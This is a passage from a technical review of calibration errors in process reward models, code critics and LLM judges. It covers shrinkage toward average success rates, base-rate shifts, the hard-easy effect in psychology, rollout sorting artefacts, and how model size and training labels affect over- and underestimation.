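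A program also has to pass every test to earn a 1. If it had a 98 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 67 percent of the time, even though the code could look right almost everywhere. With a mathematics problem, the judge can at least solve the problem itself and compare a single final answer with its own.

This explains why the judge has trouble distinguishing good programs from bad ones, but it doesn't fully explain why the scores are too high. Even without access to the hidden tests, the judge could be calibrated if it scored these programs at about 0.74, the rate at which they pass. Its scores evidently allow too little for errors it can't detect. Agnihotri and Kapoor present the explanation as their interpretation of the result and don't report which tests the high-scoring programs failed.

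### Critics trained on test results

Several code verifiers, often called critics, do learn from test results. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) compared four critics that predict whether a program will pass. A language model prompted without training for the task had an ECE of 0.213, a critic trained to rank programs had 0.124, a reward model that outputs a single number had 0.108, and their own critic, trained alongside the policy, had 0.061. They also report that the prompted critic often predicted a pass for plausible but wrong programs, which suggests overconfidence, but they give no signed error.

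Their ECE pools attempts from four benchmarks of very different difficulty, so opposite errors on easy and hard problems could cancel within a bin. Before training, the policy solved 71 percent of the problems in HumanEval+, which asks for short functions, and 19 percent of those in APPS, which has longer contest problems.

Cao and He also report inconsistent ranking figures for their own critic, an AUC of 0.728 and a rank correlation of 0.71 between scores and test results. With pass/fail results and an AUC of 0.728, the rank correlation can be at most about 0.39, so either the two figures come from different groupings of the data or one of them is wrong.

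Some papers use "calibrated" to mean something other than a match between scores and success rates. Cao and He decide how much to trust their critic on a problem by checking whether it ranks passing programs above failing ones, and call this a calibration check. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for software agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. Its main results cover ranking, selection and early stopping, in which an agent keeps trying until an attempt scores above 0.5.

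One version of the critic needed an average of 1.35 attempts and another needed 1.76. Wang and colleagues take the lower average as a sign of better-calibrated scores. But a critic that gave every attempt a score of 0.6 would always stop after one, so the number of attempts measures only how often scores clear the threshold.

### Underestimating a stronger agent

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful calibration figures for conventionally trained code verifiers. Its verifier reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a software problem and answers YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The training labels come from tests that failed before the fix and should pass after it.

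They compared this verifier, SWE-RM, with two earlier ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each of three policies attempted every issue 32 times, for 16,000 attempts per policy. The table gives the ECE.

| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.164 | 0.223 | 0.283 |
| DeepSWE | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.139 |
| SWE-RM | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

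The issues are the same in every column, but they are easier for a stronger policy. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves 51.6 percent in a single attempt, and Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67.0 percent. OpenHands-LM-32B appears to be the weakest, since it does worst even when a verifier picks the best of its 32 attempts.

For the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE verifiers, ECE rises as the policy gets stronger, whereas for process reward models on MATH500 and AIME it usually falls. If these verifiers were mainly overconfident, a higher success rate should shrink the error unless their scores rose even faster. A simpler explanation is that they underestimate the stronger policies. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so the table isn't enough to confirm this. A stronger policy's failed attempts could also look more convincing. For SWE-RM, ECE falls as the policy gets stronger, perhaps because its training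 data included attempts by both Qwen policies.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real software projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. When such a test rejects a working fix, the verifier's high score for that fix wrongly counts as an overestimate.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that underestimation occurs. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the mix of successful and failed attempts. The ECE on Qwen3-Coder-Max was 0.121 when the training data had two successes for every failure, and 0.541 when it had eight failures for every success. Overestimation can account for at most 0.33 of the larger error, because 67 percent of the evaluated attempts succeeded and no score can exceed 1. At least 0.21 must therefore come from scores that were too low.

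The ECE didn't change steadily between those two mixes: it was 0.371 with two failures per success and 0.299 with four. It more than quadrupled between the extremes, but ranking barely changed. AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.738, and the share of issues solved by choosing the best of 32 attempts fell from 71.0 to 70.6 percent.

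## Why would one model err in opposite directions on hard and easy problems?

The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* scored answers slightly too low on the full set of training problems and too high on the hard ones. A single cause can produce both errors, even in a reward model that makes the best possible use of its information.

### Shrinkage toward the average

In a simple example, a policy faces equal numbers of hard, medium and easy problems. It succeeds 10 percent of the time on the hard ones, 50 percent on the medium ones and 90 percent on the easy ones. For half of the problems of each kind, a reward model gives the correct success rate as its score. It can't distinguish the three kinds among the rest, so it scores each of those 0.5, the average success rate over all the problems.

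| Success rate | Scores | Average score | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | half 0.1, half 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

This reward model is overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones, yet it is perfectly calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Problems with a score of 0.1 are solved 10 percent of the time, and those with a score of 0.9 are solved 90 percent. Of every four problems with a score of 0.5, two are of medium difficulty, one is hard and one is easy, so their average success rate is 50 percent.

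When a reward model is uncertain about a problem, its score moves toward the average, which is too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. This is called shrinkage. Training encourages it because a score of 0.5 gives the lowest average loss on problems the model doesn't recognize.

The amount of shrinkage has a simple formula. Let r be the score and q the true success rate. If the scores are calibrated, problems with score r have an average success rate of r, and it follows that the covariance of r and q equals the variance of r. The best-fitting line for score against success rate therefore has the slope

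Var(r) / Var(q).

In the example, the slope is 0.053 / 0.107 = 0.5. The success rate rises by 0.8 from the hard problems to the easy ones, but the average score rises by only 0.4. The slope would be 0 for a constant guess and 1 for perfect knowledge.

A reward model can be calibrated at every score and also have no average error at any level of difficulty only if its score r equals the true chance of success q on every problem. If it is calibrated at every score, the average of rq equals the average of r². If it has no average error at any value of q, the average of rq also equals the average of q². The average of (r − q)² is then zero, so r and q never differ. A reward model with imperfect information therefore has to fail at least one of the two conditions.

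The text a reward model scores doesn't identify which policy will continue from the prefix, so training on several policies pulls the score toward their average success rate. That average is too low for the strong policies and too high for the weak ones.

### Subsets that a model can recognize

A reward model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on a subset of problems. Whether this is a flaw in the model depends on how the subset was chosen.

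Suppose the training data contain olympiad problems and grade-school problems that are easy to tell apart from their text. A reward model that scored both kinds too close to their joint average could lower its loss by treating them separately. Once it has fully minimised the loss, its average error is zero on every subset it can recognize from the text, as long as new problems resemble those in training. This doesn't necessarily hold for a subset defined by the policy's success rate, because the text doesn't include that rate. MATH's difficulty levels are an intermediate case, since a problem's wording gives many clues to its level but doesn't fully determine it.

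Not knowing the difficulty is therefore a weak explanation for very large errors on AIME. A model could learn to recognize competition problems and give them low scores, but only if its training data included success rates for similar problems. Park and colleagues class AIME as out-of-distribution, so the training data may have lacked those rates.

### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists call this pattern the "hard-easy effect" and argued about it for decades. In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general knowledge question, such as which of two countries has the larger population, and say how confident they are on a scale from 50 to 100 percent. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported overconfidence on sets of questions where people got fewer than about 75 percent right, and underconfidence on easier sets. Many psychologists blamed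 faulty thinking, such as a habit of recalling only the evidence that supports one's answer.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, offered a statistical explanation. They reanalyzed three studies in two ways. The judgments looked overconfident when they grouped them by stated probability and checked how often people were right, but the same judgments looked underconfident when they grouped them by true probability and averaged the stated probabilities. Their model, in which random error disturbs otherwise accurate judgments, produces both results.

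A small change to the three-problem example does the same. When the reward model doesn't recognize a problem, let it pick 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at random instead of giving 0.5. Its average score is still 0.3 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so anyone who sorts by success rate will see the same underestimation of easy problems as before. But problems with a score of 0.9 now succeed only 70 percent of the time, so anyone who sorts by score will conclude that high scores are overconfident. Both are right. (Measured against the true success rates, the Brier score doubles from 0.053 to 0.107, so the guessing does have a cost.)

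Expected calibration error (ECE) and reliability diagrams group results by the reward model's score, while claims about hard and easy problems group them by actual success rate. The same model can therefore underestimate easy programs even if its high-scoring programs fail more often than their scores imply.

*Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance* points out that rational Bayesian updating, which combines prior expectations with new evidence, produces the same pattern without random error. The reward model that falls back on 0.5 is an example.

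Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, made the most detailed case against the psychological explanations. One of their objections is that when someone's true confidence is near the top of the scale, random error can lower the answer much more than it can raise it. Reward models face the same limit at the bottom. Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4 percent of the AIME problems, so a reward model could underestimate its chance of success there by at most about 0.004 on average. Some overestimation was almost inevitable, so only its size is informative.

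Juslin and colleagues also examined how researchers choose questions, comparing 95 sets of results from ordinary quizzes with 35 sets from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73 percent in both groups. Accuracy was 64 percent on the ordinary quizzes and 72 percent on the random samples, so the random samples showed almost no overconfidence. They think quiz writers favor trick questions, where a normally reliable clue points to the wrong answer.

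A similar issue arises when researchers select problems because a policy failed to solve them. These problems tend to be harder than they look, so a reward model, which can judge them only by appearance, will tend to overestimate the chance of success.

Harvey (1997) disputed the view that overconfidence was mostly an artefact, arguing that some of it remains after researchers correct the selection of questions. He also objected that those who blame random error use the word "overconfidence" for something different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) separately criticised the paper by Erev and colleagues in the same journal that had published it.

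Language models' stated confidence is also too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on the hardest version of a lifespan-guessing task, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true rate was 9.6 percent, while on the easiest version, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true rate was 92.0 percent.

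### Sorting and scoring with the same rollouts

Shrinkage is a real property of the scores and would remain even with unlimited rollouts. With only a few rollouts, a measurement artefact can produce the same pattern.

Suppose every prefix has a true success rate of 0.5 and the reward model scores each one at 0.5. A researcher runs eight rollouts from each prefix and calls it hard if three or fewer succeed and easy if five or more do. By luck alone, about 36 percent of the prefixes will count as hard, with an average measured rate of 0.31. Another 36 percent will count as easy, with an average of 0.69. The reward model seems to overestimate the hard group by 0.19 and underestimate the easy group by 0.19, although all its scores are correct and the prefixes are equally difficult.

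When difficulty does vary, the artefact adds to the shrinkage. The earlier reward model recognizes half of the problems and gives the rest 0.5. If a problem counts as hard when at most two of eight rollouts succeed, the model overestimates the chance of success on hard problems by an average of 0.17. The error appears to be 0.22 when it is measured with the same eight rollouts that defined the group.

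The remedy is to use one set of rollouts to identify the hard problems and a fresh set to measure the success rate. If a problem's success rate was low by chance in the first set, it is no more likely to be low by chance in the second.

Juslin and colleagues applied this remedy to people, using a method from Joshua Klayman and colleagues. They split the questions in 17 data sets from their own laboratory, using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. Overconfidence fell by 0.063 for every 10-point rise in accuracy before the split, and by 0.042 after it. When they also corrected for the ends of the scale, the figure was 0.020, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution because each correction rests on assumptions and mistakes could accumulate. They also distinguish these artefacts from regression in the true values, which they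 regard as a more genuine effect. Shrinkage amounts to regression in the true values.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further. Let d be the proportion of correct answers on a test and f the average confidence. The overconfidence on that test is f − d, and across many tests

Cov(d, f − d) = Cov(d, f) − Var(d).

The hard-easy effect is guaranteed to appear if average confidence varies less than accuracy does. Merkle shows that it appears even when a person's confidence in each answer exactly equals the chance of being right, because a lucky test raises accuracy without raising confidence. He concludes that the effect can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

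This conclusion is too strong for reward models if it covers the size of the effect as well as its existence. Merkle's tests all draw questions from the same pool, so the tests differ in difficulty only by chance. MATH500 and AIME actually differ in difficulty, and chance matters less as researchers add problems and rollouts. A hard-easy pattern alone is weak evidence of a fault, but a large pattern in a large sample shows that the scores respond too little to difficulty.

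The artefact probably doesn't explain the overconfidence on hard problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose those problems using eight attempts by the untrained policy, then measured the judge's error on new answers that the policy wrote during training.

### When the share of correct answers changes

Shrinkage pulls scores toward the average success rate in the training or calibration data. If new problems have a different average success rate, the scores will tend to be wrong by a predictable amount.

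Let π be the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

[P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] × [π / (1 − π)].

Assume that a change of problems alters the base rate but leaves the distribution of scores within correct answers, and within wrong answers, exactly as it was. The first bracket then stays the same. If the base rate moves from π₁ to π₂, a calibrated score needs this correction:

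new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)].

Suppose a judge calibrated where 36 percent of answers are correct gives a score of 0.5, or odds of 1. The base-rate odds in that setting are 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.563. On a harder set, where 17 percent of answers are correct, the base-rate odds are 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205. The corrected odds for the score are therefore 0.205 / 0.563 = 0.364, or a probability of 0.27. On an easier set, where 72 percent are correct, the same calculation gives 0.82. Without the correction, the score of 0.5 is much too high on the harder set and much too low on the easier one.

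The correction multiplies the odds of every answer by the same number, so it never changes their order. This helps explain why ECE rose a lot in Shum and colleagues' experiment while the ranking hardly changed. In their most unbalanced mix, with eight failures for every success, 11 percent of the training attempts succeeded, compared with 67 percent of the test attempts. At those base rates, the formula turns a score of 0.5 into 0.94. The formula doesn't explain all of their results, because it implies a higher ECE with four failures per success than with two, and they found the opposite.

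The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is a closer test. It was calibrated on answers that were 36 percent correct, but only 17 percent of the answers to the hard problems were correct, so the formula implies that its scores there should be too high. Accuracy on the full set must have been at least close to 36 percent even before training, because the untrained policy solved 3,826 of the 5,584 problems in at least half of its attempts. The 72 percent accuracy on MATH500 is probably a better guide, so the formula implies scores that are too low on the full set. The observed errors are in the expected direction in both cases.

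The sizes can be checked too. Let D be the average score for correct answers minus the average score for wrong ones. If D stays fixed, the average score changes by D times the change in base rate, and the average signed error on the new set is

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − D).

On the hard problems, the judge's scores averaged roughly 0.6 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, so D is about 0.4. The expected error is 0.19 × 0.6 = 0.11, which is what Agnihotri and Kapoor measured. This agreement is only rough evidence, because both averages are estimates that rely partly on the judge's average score in the same run.

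For the full set, with D = 0.4 and a base rate of 0.72, the formula predicts an error of about −0.22, several times larger than the observed −0.04 to −0.06. The true base rate may have been below 0.72, which would explain part of the gap. But the assumption of fixed score distributions also fails. AUC depends only on those distributions, so it would be the same everywhere if they were fixed. It was similar on MATH answers from the collection used for calibration (0.877) and on the hard problems (0.89), but higher on the full set (0.956). The judge separated correct and wrong answers much better there, which probably means a larger D and a smaller error.

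So the change in base rate can account for most or all of the overconfidence on the hard problems. On the full set, it would produce an error in the right direction but much larger than the one observed.

### Telling shrinkage from optimism

A reward model can also be optimistic in general, which raises its scores on problems of every difficulty. If the model in the three-problem example added 0.15 to each score, its average errors would be +0.35 on hard problems, +0.15 on medium ones and −0.05 on easy ones. The errors on hard and easy problems would still have opposite signs, so the signs alone can't separate the effect of shrinkage from that of optimism.

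Researchers can tell optimism from shrinkage by averaging the signed error over all the problems. The average is zero for the original model and +0.15 for the optimistic one. This works only if the test set has the same mix of difficulty as the training data. If a researcher removed the easy problems from the example, shrinkage alone would give an average error of +0.10 and look like optimism.

Held-out problems from Qiao and colleagues' training collection come close to meeting this condition, and the errors there centred on zero, as they should under shrinkage alone. The positive errors that Park and colleagues found are harder to explain by shrinkage. They tend to be positive even on MATH500, where one of the policies tested solves 80 percent of the problems. Shrinkage could raise the average score above 80 percent only by pulling it toward an even higher average. This is possible for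 a model trained to judge steps, since most steps in its training data may have been correct, but general optimism is an equally good explanation.

Juslin and colleagues proposed a similar standard for people. Overconfidence on hard questions has many explanations other than bias, so the convincing evidence for a bias would be overconfidence on questions that people usually get right. For reward models, this means that overestimating the chance of success on easy problems is the strongest evidence of optimism.

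A fuller test would plot average score against success rate, using separate rollouts to measure difficulty. Qiao and colleagues ran 16 rollouts per prefix, so they could use eight to sort the prefixes by difficulty and the other eight to measure success. Shrinkage would produce a line with a slope below 1, with the average score equal to the true success rate at the training average, while optimism would raise the whole line. The sorting would still put some problems of medium difficulty in the hard group, so the test would slightly understate the shrinkage. In the earlier example, it would give 0.17 instead of 0.20.

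The same precaution applies to the answers and rewards that Agnihotri and Kapoor plan to release. In their analysis of ranking, they group problems by how many of the eight answers in a training batch were correct. Using those groups to measure signed error would bring back the sorting artefact, so the untrained policy's earlier attempts would be a better measure of difficulty.

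## Do larger or stronger models reduce the error?

A stronger policy affects the error by raising the success rate that the score is supposed to match, while a larger reward model changes the scores without making the solutions more likely to succeed.

### The order of the policies reverses on AIME

Park and colleagues say that process reward models overestimate success more for weaker policies, because the reward models are "designed to estimate success in a model-agnostic manner". Their MATH500 results fit this. The ECE is 0.28 for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the six policies, and 0.10 for Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest. Between these two, the ECE falls almost steadily as the solve rate rises.

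The order nearly reverses on AIME. The table lists the policies from weakest to strongest by AIME solve rate. The average score is an estimate equal to the solve rate plus the ECE.

| Policy | Solved | Average score | ECE | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 8% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
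| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9% | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The strongest policy has more than twice the ECE of the weakest, but the weakest policy has the largest average calibration error, which weights every non-empty bin equally.

Average calibration error is closer to measuring how wrong a given score is, however often the policy gets it, while ECE measures how wrong the scores are on the prefixes the policy actually writes. A score of 0.9 probably overestimates Llama-3.2-1B's chance of success by more than R1-Qwen-7B's, but Llama-3.2-1B gets far fewer scores of 0.9.

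Average calibration error is also not very informative for a policy that almost never succeeds. Because successes are rare in every bin, the gap in each bin is roughly the bin's average score, and those averages are spread evenly from near 0 to near 1. Any reward model whose scores reached every bin would get an error of about 0.5, so the 0.49 for Llama-3.2-1B was nearly guaranteed.

The reversal in ECE is probably not due to the small sample of 60 problems. The difference between 0.24 and 0.51 is nearly three standard errors even on pessimistic assumptions. The reversal also appears in Ma and colleagues' rescoring of the same solutions. There, Llama-3.2-1B has the largest ECE on MATH but nearly the smallest on AIME, where R1-Qwen-7B has the largest.

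So the claim that weaker policies make overestimation worse holds on MATH500 but depends on the measure on AIME.

### Wrong steps that look right

The reversal seems to come from the text that the policies write. Before a policy has written anything, the reward model receives only the question, so every policy gets the same score. Park and colleagues use this score to decide how many solutions to sample, up to 64. If r is the score, a 99 percent chance of at least one correct solution takes

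log(0.01) / log(1 − r)

samples, rounded up. The rule stops at one sample only when r is at least 0.99. With the uncorrected scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it asked for an average of 1.04 samples on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME, whichever policy was in use. Averages that low are possible only if the mean score was at least 0.98 on MATH500 and 0.96 on AIME.

Before the policies start writing, the weaker one has the larger error. On AIME, the score is too high by at least 0.95 for Llama-3.2-1B and at least 0.82 for R1-Qwen-7B. Once the policies start writing, the average score falls to about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B but only to about 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B, which fails 86 percent of the time.

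The reward model evidently gives higher scores to policies that write better. Between the weakest and strongest policies, the average score rises by about 0.4 on both AIME and MATH500. The solve rate rises by 0.57 on MATH500, more than the score does, so the error shrinks. On AIME the solve rate rises by only 0.14, so the error grows.

Stronger policies may make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* supports this hypothesis with a different kind of scorer, a language model that reasons in words before accepting or rejecting an answer. The paper used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to write solutions and to judge them. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the judges caught substantially fewer of the wrong answers but recognized only slightly more of the correct ones.

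A short calculation shows how this could reverse the order of the policies. Suppose a verifier gives accepted answers a score of 1 and rejected answers a score of 0. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Its average signed error is

(1 − p)f − pm.

Suppose f is 0.2 for a weak policy's answers and 0.5 for a strong policy's, and m is 0.1 for both. The solve rates below are close to those of Llama-3.2-1B and R1-Qwen-7B, but the acceptance rates are invented.

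| Problems | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | solves 23%, error +0.13 | solves 76%, error +0.04 |
| Harder | solves 0%, error +0.20 | solves 14%, error +0.42 |

The strong policy makes so few mistakes on the easier problems that it hardly matters how convincing they are. But most of its answers to the harder problems are wrong, and the reward model accepts half of those wrong answers.

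The average error can't exceed 1 − p, so it must fall again once a policy solves most of the problems. None of the six policies that Park and colleagues tested is near that point on AIME. They all have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the best solves 14 percent of the problems, so the rise in error with strength shouldn't be extrapolated to policies that solve most of AIME.

Policy strength doesn't fully explain the error either. R1-Llama-8B solves slightly fewer AIME problems than either Qwen policy, yet its ECE is higher than theirs. The reward model may score too highly the writing style that the two R1 policies learned from DeepSeek-R1. This is a guess, and testing it would require policies of equal strength that write differently.

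### Two parts of the error, and both can move

Qiao and colleagues' identity separates "PRM uncertainty" from "policy uncertainty". The first is the reward model's error in estimating the labelling policy's success rate. The second is the labelling policy's success rate minus that of the policy in use.

For a fixed prefix, a stronger policy can only help, because it reduces the difference in success rates and does not change the reward model's own error. If the difference becomes negative, it starts to offset overestimation. But a stronger policy also generates different prefixes, and the reward model may be less accurate on those.

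Suppose the reward model gives a weak policy's prefixes an average score of 0.25. The labelling policy would succeed from 15 percent of them and the weak policy from almost none. Of the 0.25 error, 0.10 comes from the reward model and 0.15 from the difference between the policies. Now suppose a stronger policy's prefixes have an average score of 0.65, and the labelling policy would succeed from 20 percent of them and the stronger policy from 15 percent. The difference between the policies now adds only 0.05, but the reward model's own error is 0.45, so the total doubles to 0.50. These numbers are invented, though the totals are close to those for Llama-3.2-1B and R1-Qwen-7B on AIME.

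Qiao and colleagues built their reward model on InternVL3-8B and trained it on success rates measured with models from the older InternVL2.5 series. They tested the policy difference more directly by switching to a weaker policy, InternVL2.5-2B, for the rollouts, and the errors became positive on average.

The more informative of the two tests with the small model uses UniGeo, a set of geometry problems from the training collection. InternVL2.5-2B only had to continue prefixes taken from held-out data, so the reward model was scoring the kind of text it had trained on, and the main change was which model finished the solution. In the other test, on MathVision, the small model also wrote the prefixes, and the problems were unfamiliar. The bias was larger there, but the increase can't be attributed to the weaker policy alone.

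Even the UniGeo test lacks a proper control. Qiao and colleagues show errors centred on zero for MathV360K, a different part of the collection, but no matching histogram for UniGeo with the original success rates. The training collection records how many of 16 rollouts succeeded from each prefix, so subtracting the small model's success rate from that original rate would measure the policy difference without involving the reward model. They also give no averages for their histograms, so the size of the shift is unknown.

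A weaker policy can't be the only cause of overestimation in the paper's main results. InternVL3-8B, one of the two policies evaluated there, is newer than the models that supplied the labels. If it is also stronger, the policy difference is negative, so the reward model's own error must be larger than the total overestimation.

The more accurate of the two policies also does not reliably have the smaller error. It has the higher ECE on MathVision, MathVista and MMStar. It has the lower ECE only on MathVerse, but that result deserves some extra weight because the difference there (0.29 against 0.22) is the only one clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

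Researchers could separate the effect of the policy that wrote a prefix from the effect of the policy that continues it by having each policy continue the others' prefixes. Any difference in success rates from the same prefix would be due to the policy that continues it. If the errors for one continuing policy change depending on which policy wrote the prefix, the cause is the writing. The two effects can't be separated in Park and colleagues' data because each policy continued only its own solutions.

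### Is a 72-billion-parameter reward model better calibrated?

A limited search found no study that measures the calibration of one type of process reward model at several sizes. The three reward models that Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested all have about 7 billion parameters, and Qiao and colleagues' reward models are all built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Published comparisons of reward models of different sizes instead measure how well they find errors or choose among solutions.

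Zhang and colleagues released their Qwen reward model in two sizes, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. *GenPRM* (2025) lists results for both on ProcessBench, a test in which the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one. The table gives the percentage of solutions each model handles correctly.

| Problems | 7B: wrong solutions | 72B: wrong solutions | 7B: correct solutions | 72B: correct solutions |
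|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 78.7 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 74.2 | 90.4 | 88.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7 | 67.9 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 55.2 | 64.8 | 83.0 | 78.8 |

The larger model is better at finding errors on all four sets, by 6 to 12 percentage points. But on the sets harder than GSM8K, it also wrongly flags more correct solutions. This suggests that its scores on hard problems are lower overall, which would reduce overestimation. The evidence is weak, because the percentages depend on the cutoff for calling a step wrong and don't measure how far a score is from that cutoff.

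The larger model's score falls about as much as the smaller model's as problems get harder. ProcessBench combines the two percentages into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, F1 falls from 82.4 to 66.3 for the 7B model and from 87.3 to 71.1 for the 72B model, about 16 points in both cases.

The extra size hardly helps in choosing among solutions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) used process reward models to pick the best of 128 solutions to MATH problems, and accuracy was 64.6 percent with the 7B model and 63.6 percent with the 72B model. On olympiad problems, it was 28.9 and 29.3 percent. A 72B outcome reward model from the same Qwen family reached 70.0 percent on MATH, so the type of reward model mattered more than a tenfold increase in size.

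Size helps more in some other settings. *AgentV-RL* (2026) used untrained Qwen3 models as verifiers to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Accuracy rose from 62.2 percent with 0.6 billion parameters to 68.0 percent with 1.7 billion and 79.0 percent with 4 billion. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, going from a 7B to a 32B verifier added about 4 points, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant. Training on problems from the same domain added 10 to 11 points at either size.

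A verifier's skill at solving problems may matter least at the extremes of difficulty. *Variation in Verification* found that better problem solvers were also steadily better at judging solutions to problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems the benefit levelled off, and on hard ones it was limited by a threshold. In some cases GPT-4o improved the results no more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

If the same is true of trained reward models, making them larger may not fix their overconfidence on hard problems. A larger reward model should shrink its estimates toward the average less only if it is better at telling hard problems from easy ones. None of these studies measures that directly.

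### An error that size can't remove

Before the first step, a reward model has no clues about which policy will write the solution, so even an ideal one has to give every policy the same score. The six policies that Park and colleagues tested solve an average of 60 percent of MATH500. An average score of 0.60 would be too high by 0.38 for Llama-3.2-1B and too low by 0.20 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Over all six policies, the reward model's Brier score couldn't be below about 0.04, however large the model was. Later in a solution, the writing style may reveal which policy produced it, and a larger model might be better at recognizing that style.

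### Confidence in a model's own answers

There is more evidence about size when language models judge their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models tend to be better calibrated. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found the same when models answered without writing out their reasoning. A 70-billion-parameter model, with an ECE of 0.035, was better calibrated than an 8-billion-parameter one.

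This improvement may come from better answers rather than better judgment. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested models of different sizes on science questions and on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets. Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose toward the stated confidence, which barely changed.

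Results on mathematics in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) look similar. After standard reinforcement learning, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had accuracies of 46, 66 and 72 percent, and their ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.22 to 0.17. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 0.85, 0.88 and 0.89, which barely changes with size. With RLCR, a training method that also rewards calibrated confidence, the ECE was 0.15, 0.19 and 0.17, so the larger models no longer had lower ECE.

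When a model judges its own answers, making it larger can reduce the error by raising the accuracy that its confidence has to match. A larger reward model can't improve this way because it judges solutions it didn't produce. Their success rate stays the same, so only better scores can reduce the error.

Testing whether a larger reward model gives better scores would take fairly little compute, because it requires no new rollouts. Someone could use the 72B Qwen model to score the prefixes that Park and colleagues released, then compare its signed errors with those of the 7B model for each policy and benchmark.

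## How do the training labels and training problems shape the error?

Reward models of the same size can score the same step very differently because they were trained on different labels. Suppose a policy makes a correct start on an olympiad problem and would reach the right answer from there one time in ten. A human marker labels the start 1. A program that runs eight rollouts from that start and records the share that succeed labels it 0.1 on average. A program that records whether any of the eight succeeded labels it 1 more often than 0. Of these labels, only the share of successes would teach a reward model the true chance of success.

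### Markers, rollouts and a judge

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a public dataset in which people labeled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to MATH problems. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these labels to train ReasonEval. Each step is labeled positive, neutral (correct but no progress) or negative, and ReasonEval's validity score is the probability of positive plus the probability of neutral. A correct but useless step should therefore get the full validity score, however hard the rest of the problem is.

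Because human marking is expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps automatically. It sampled solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems and had another model, the completer, continue each solution eight times from every step. These continuations, or rollouts, produced labels for about 440,000 solutions. A step's soft label is the share of its rollouts that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does. *Math-Shepherd* trained on hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn a binary label without any change to its design.

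Zhang and colleagues also started with hard labels from eight rollouts, on about 500,000 problems. They then had a 72-billion-parameter language model check every solution step by step, and kept a solution only if the model and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. In one experiment, they kept about 40 percent of 860,000 solutions. They used this method to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Park and colleagues used for most of their results.

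### One success in eight

If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

A reward model that learns hard labels perfectly will output this number instead of p. The table compares it with two stricter rules.

| True success rate p | At least 1 of 8 | At least 4 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
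| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
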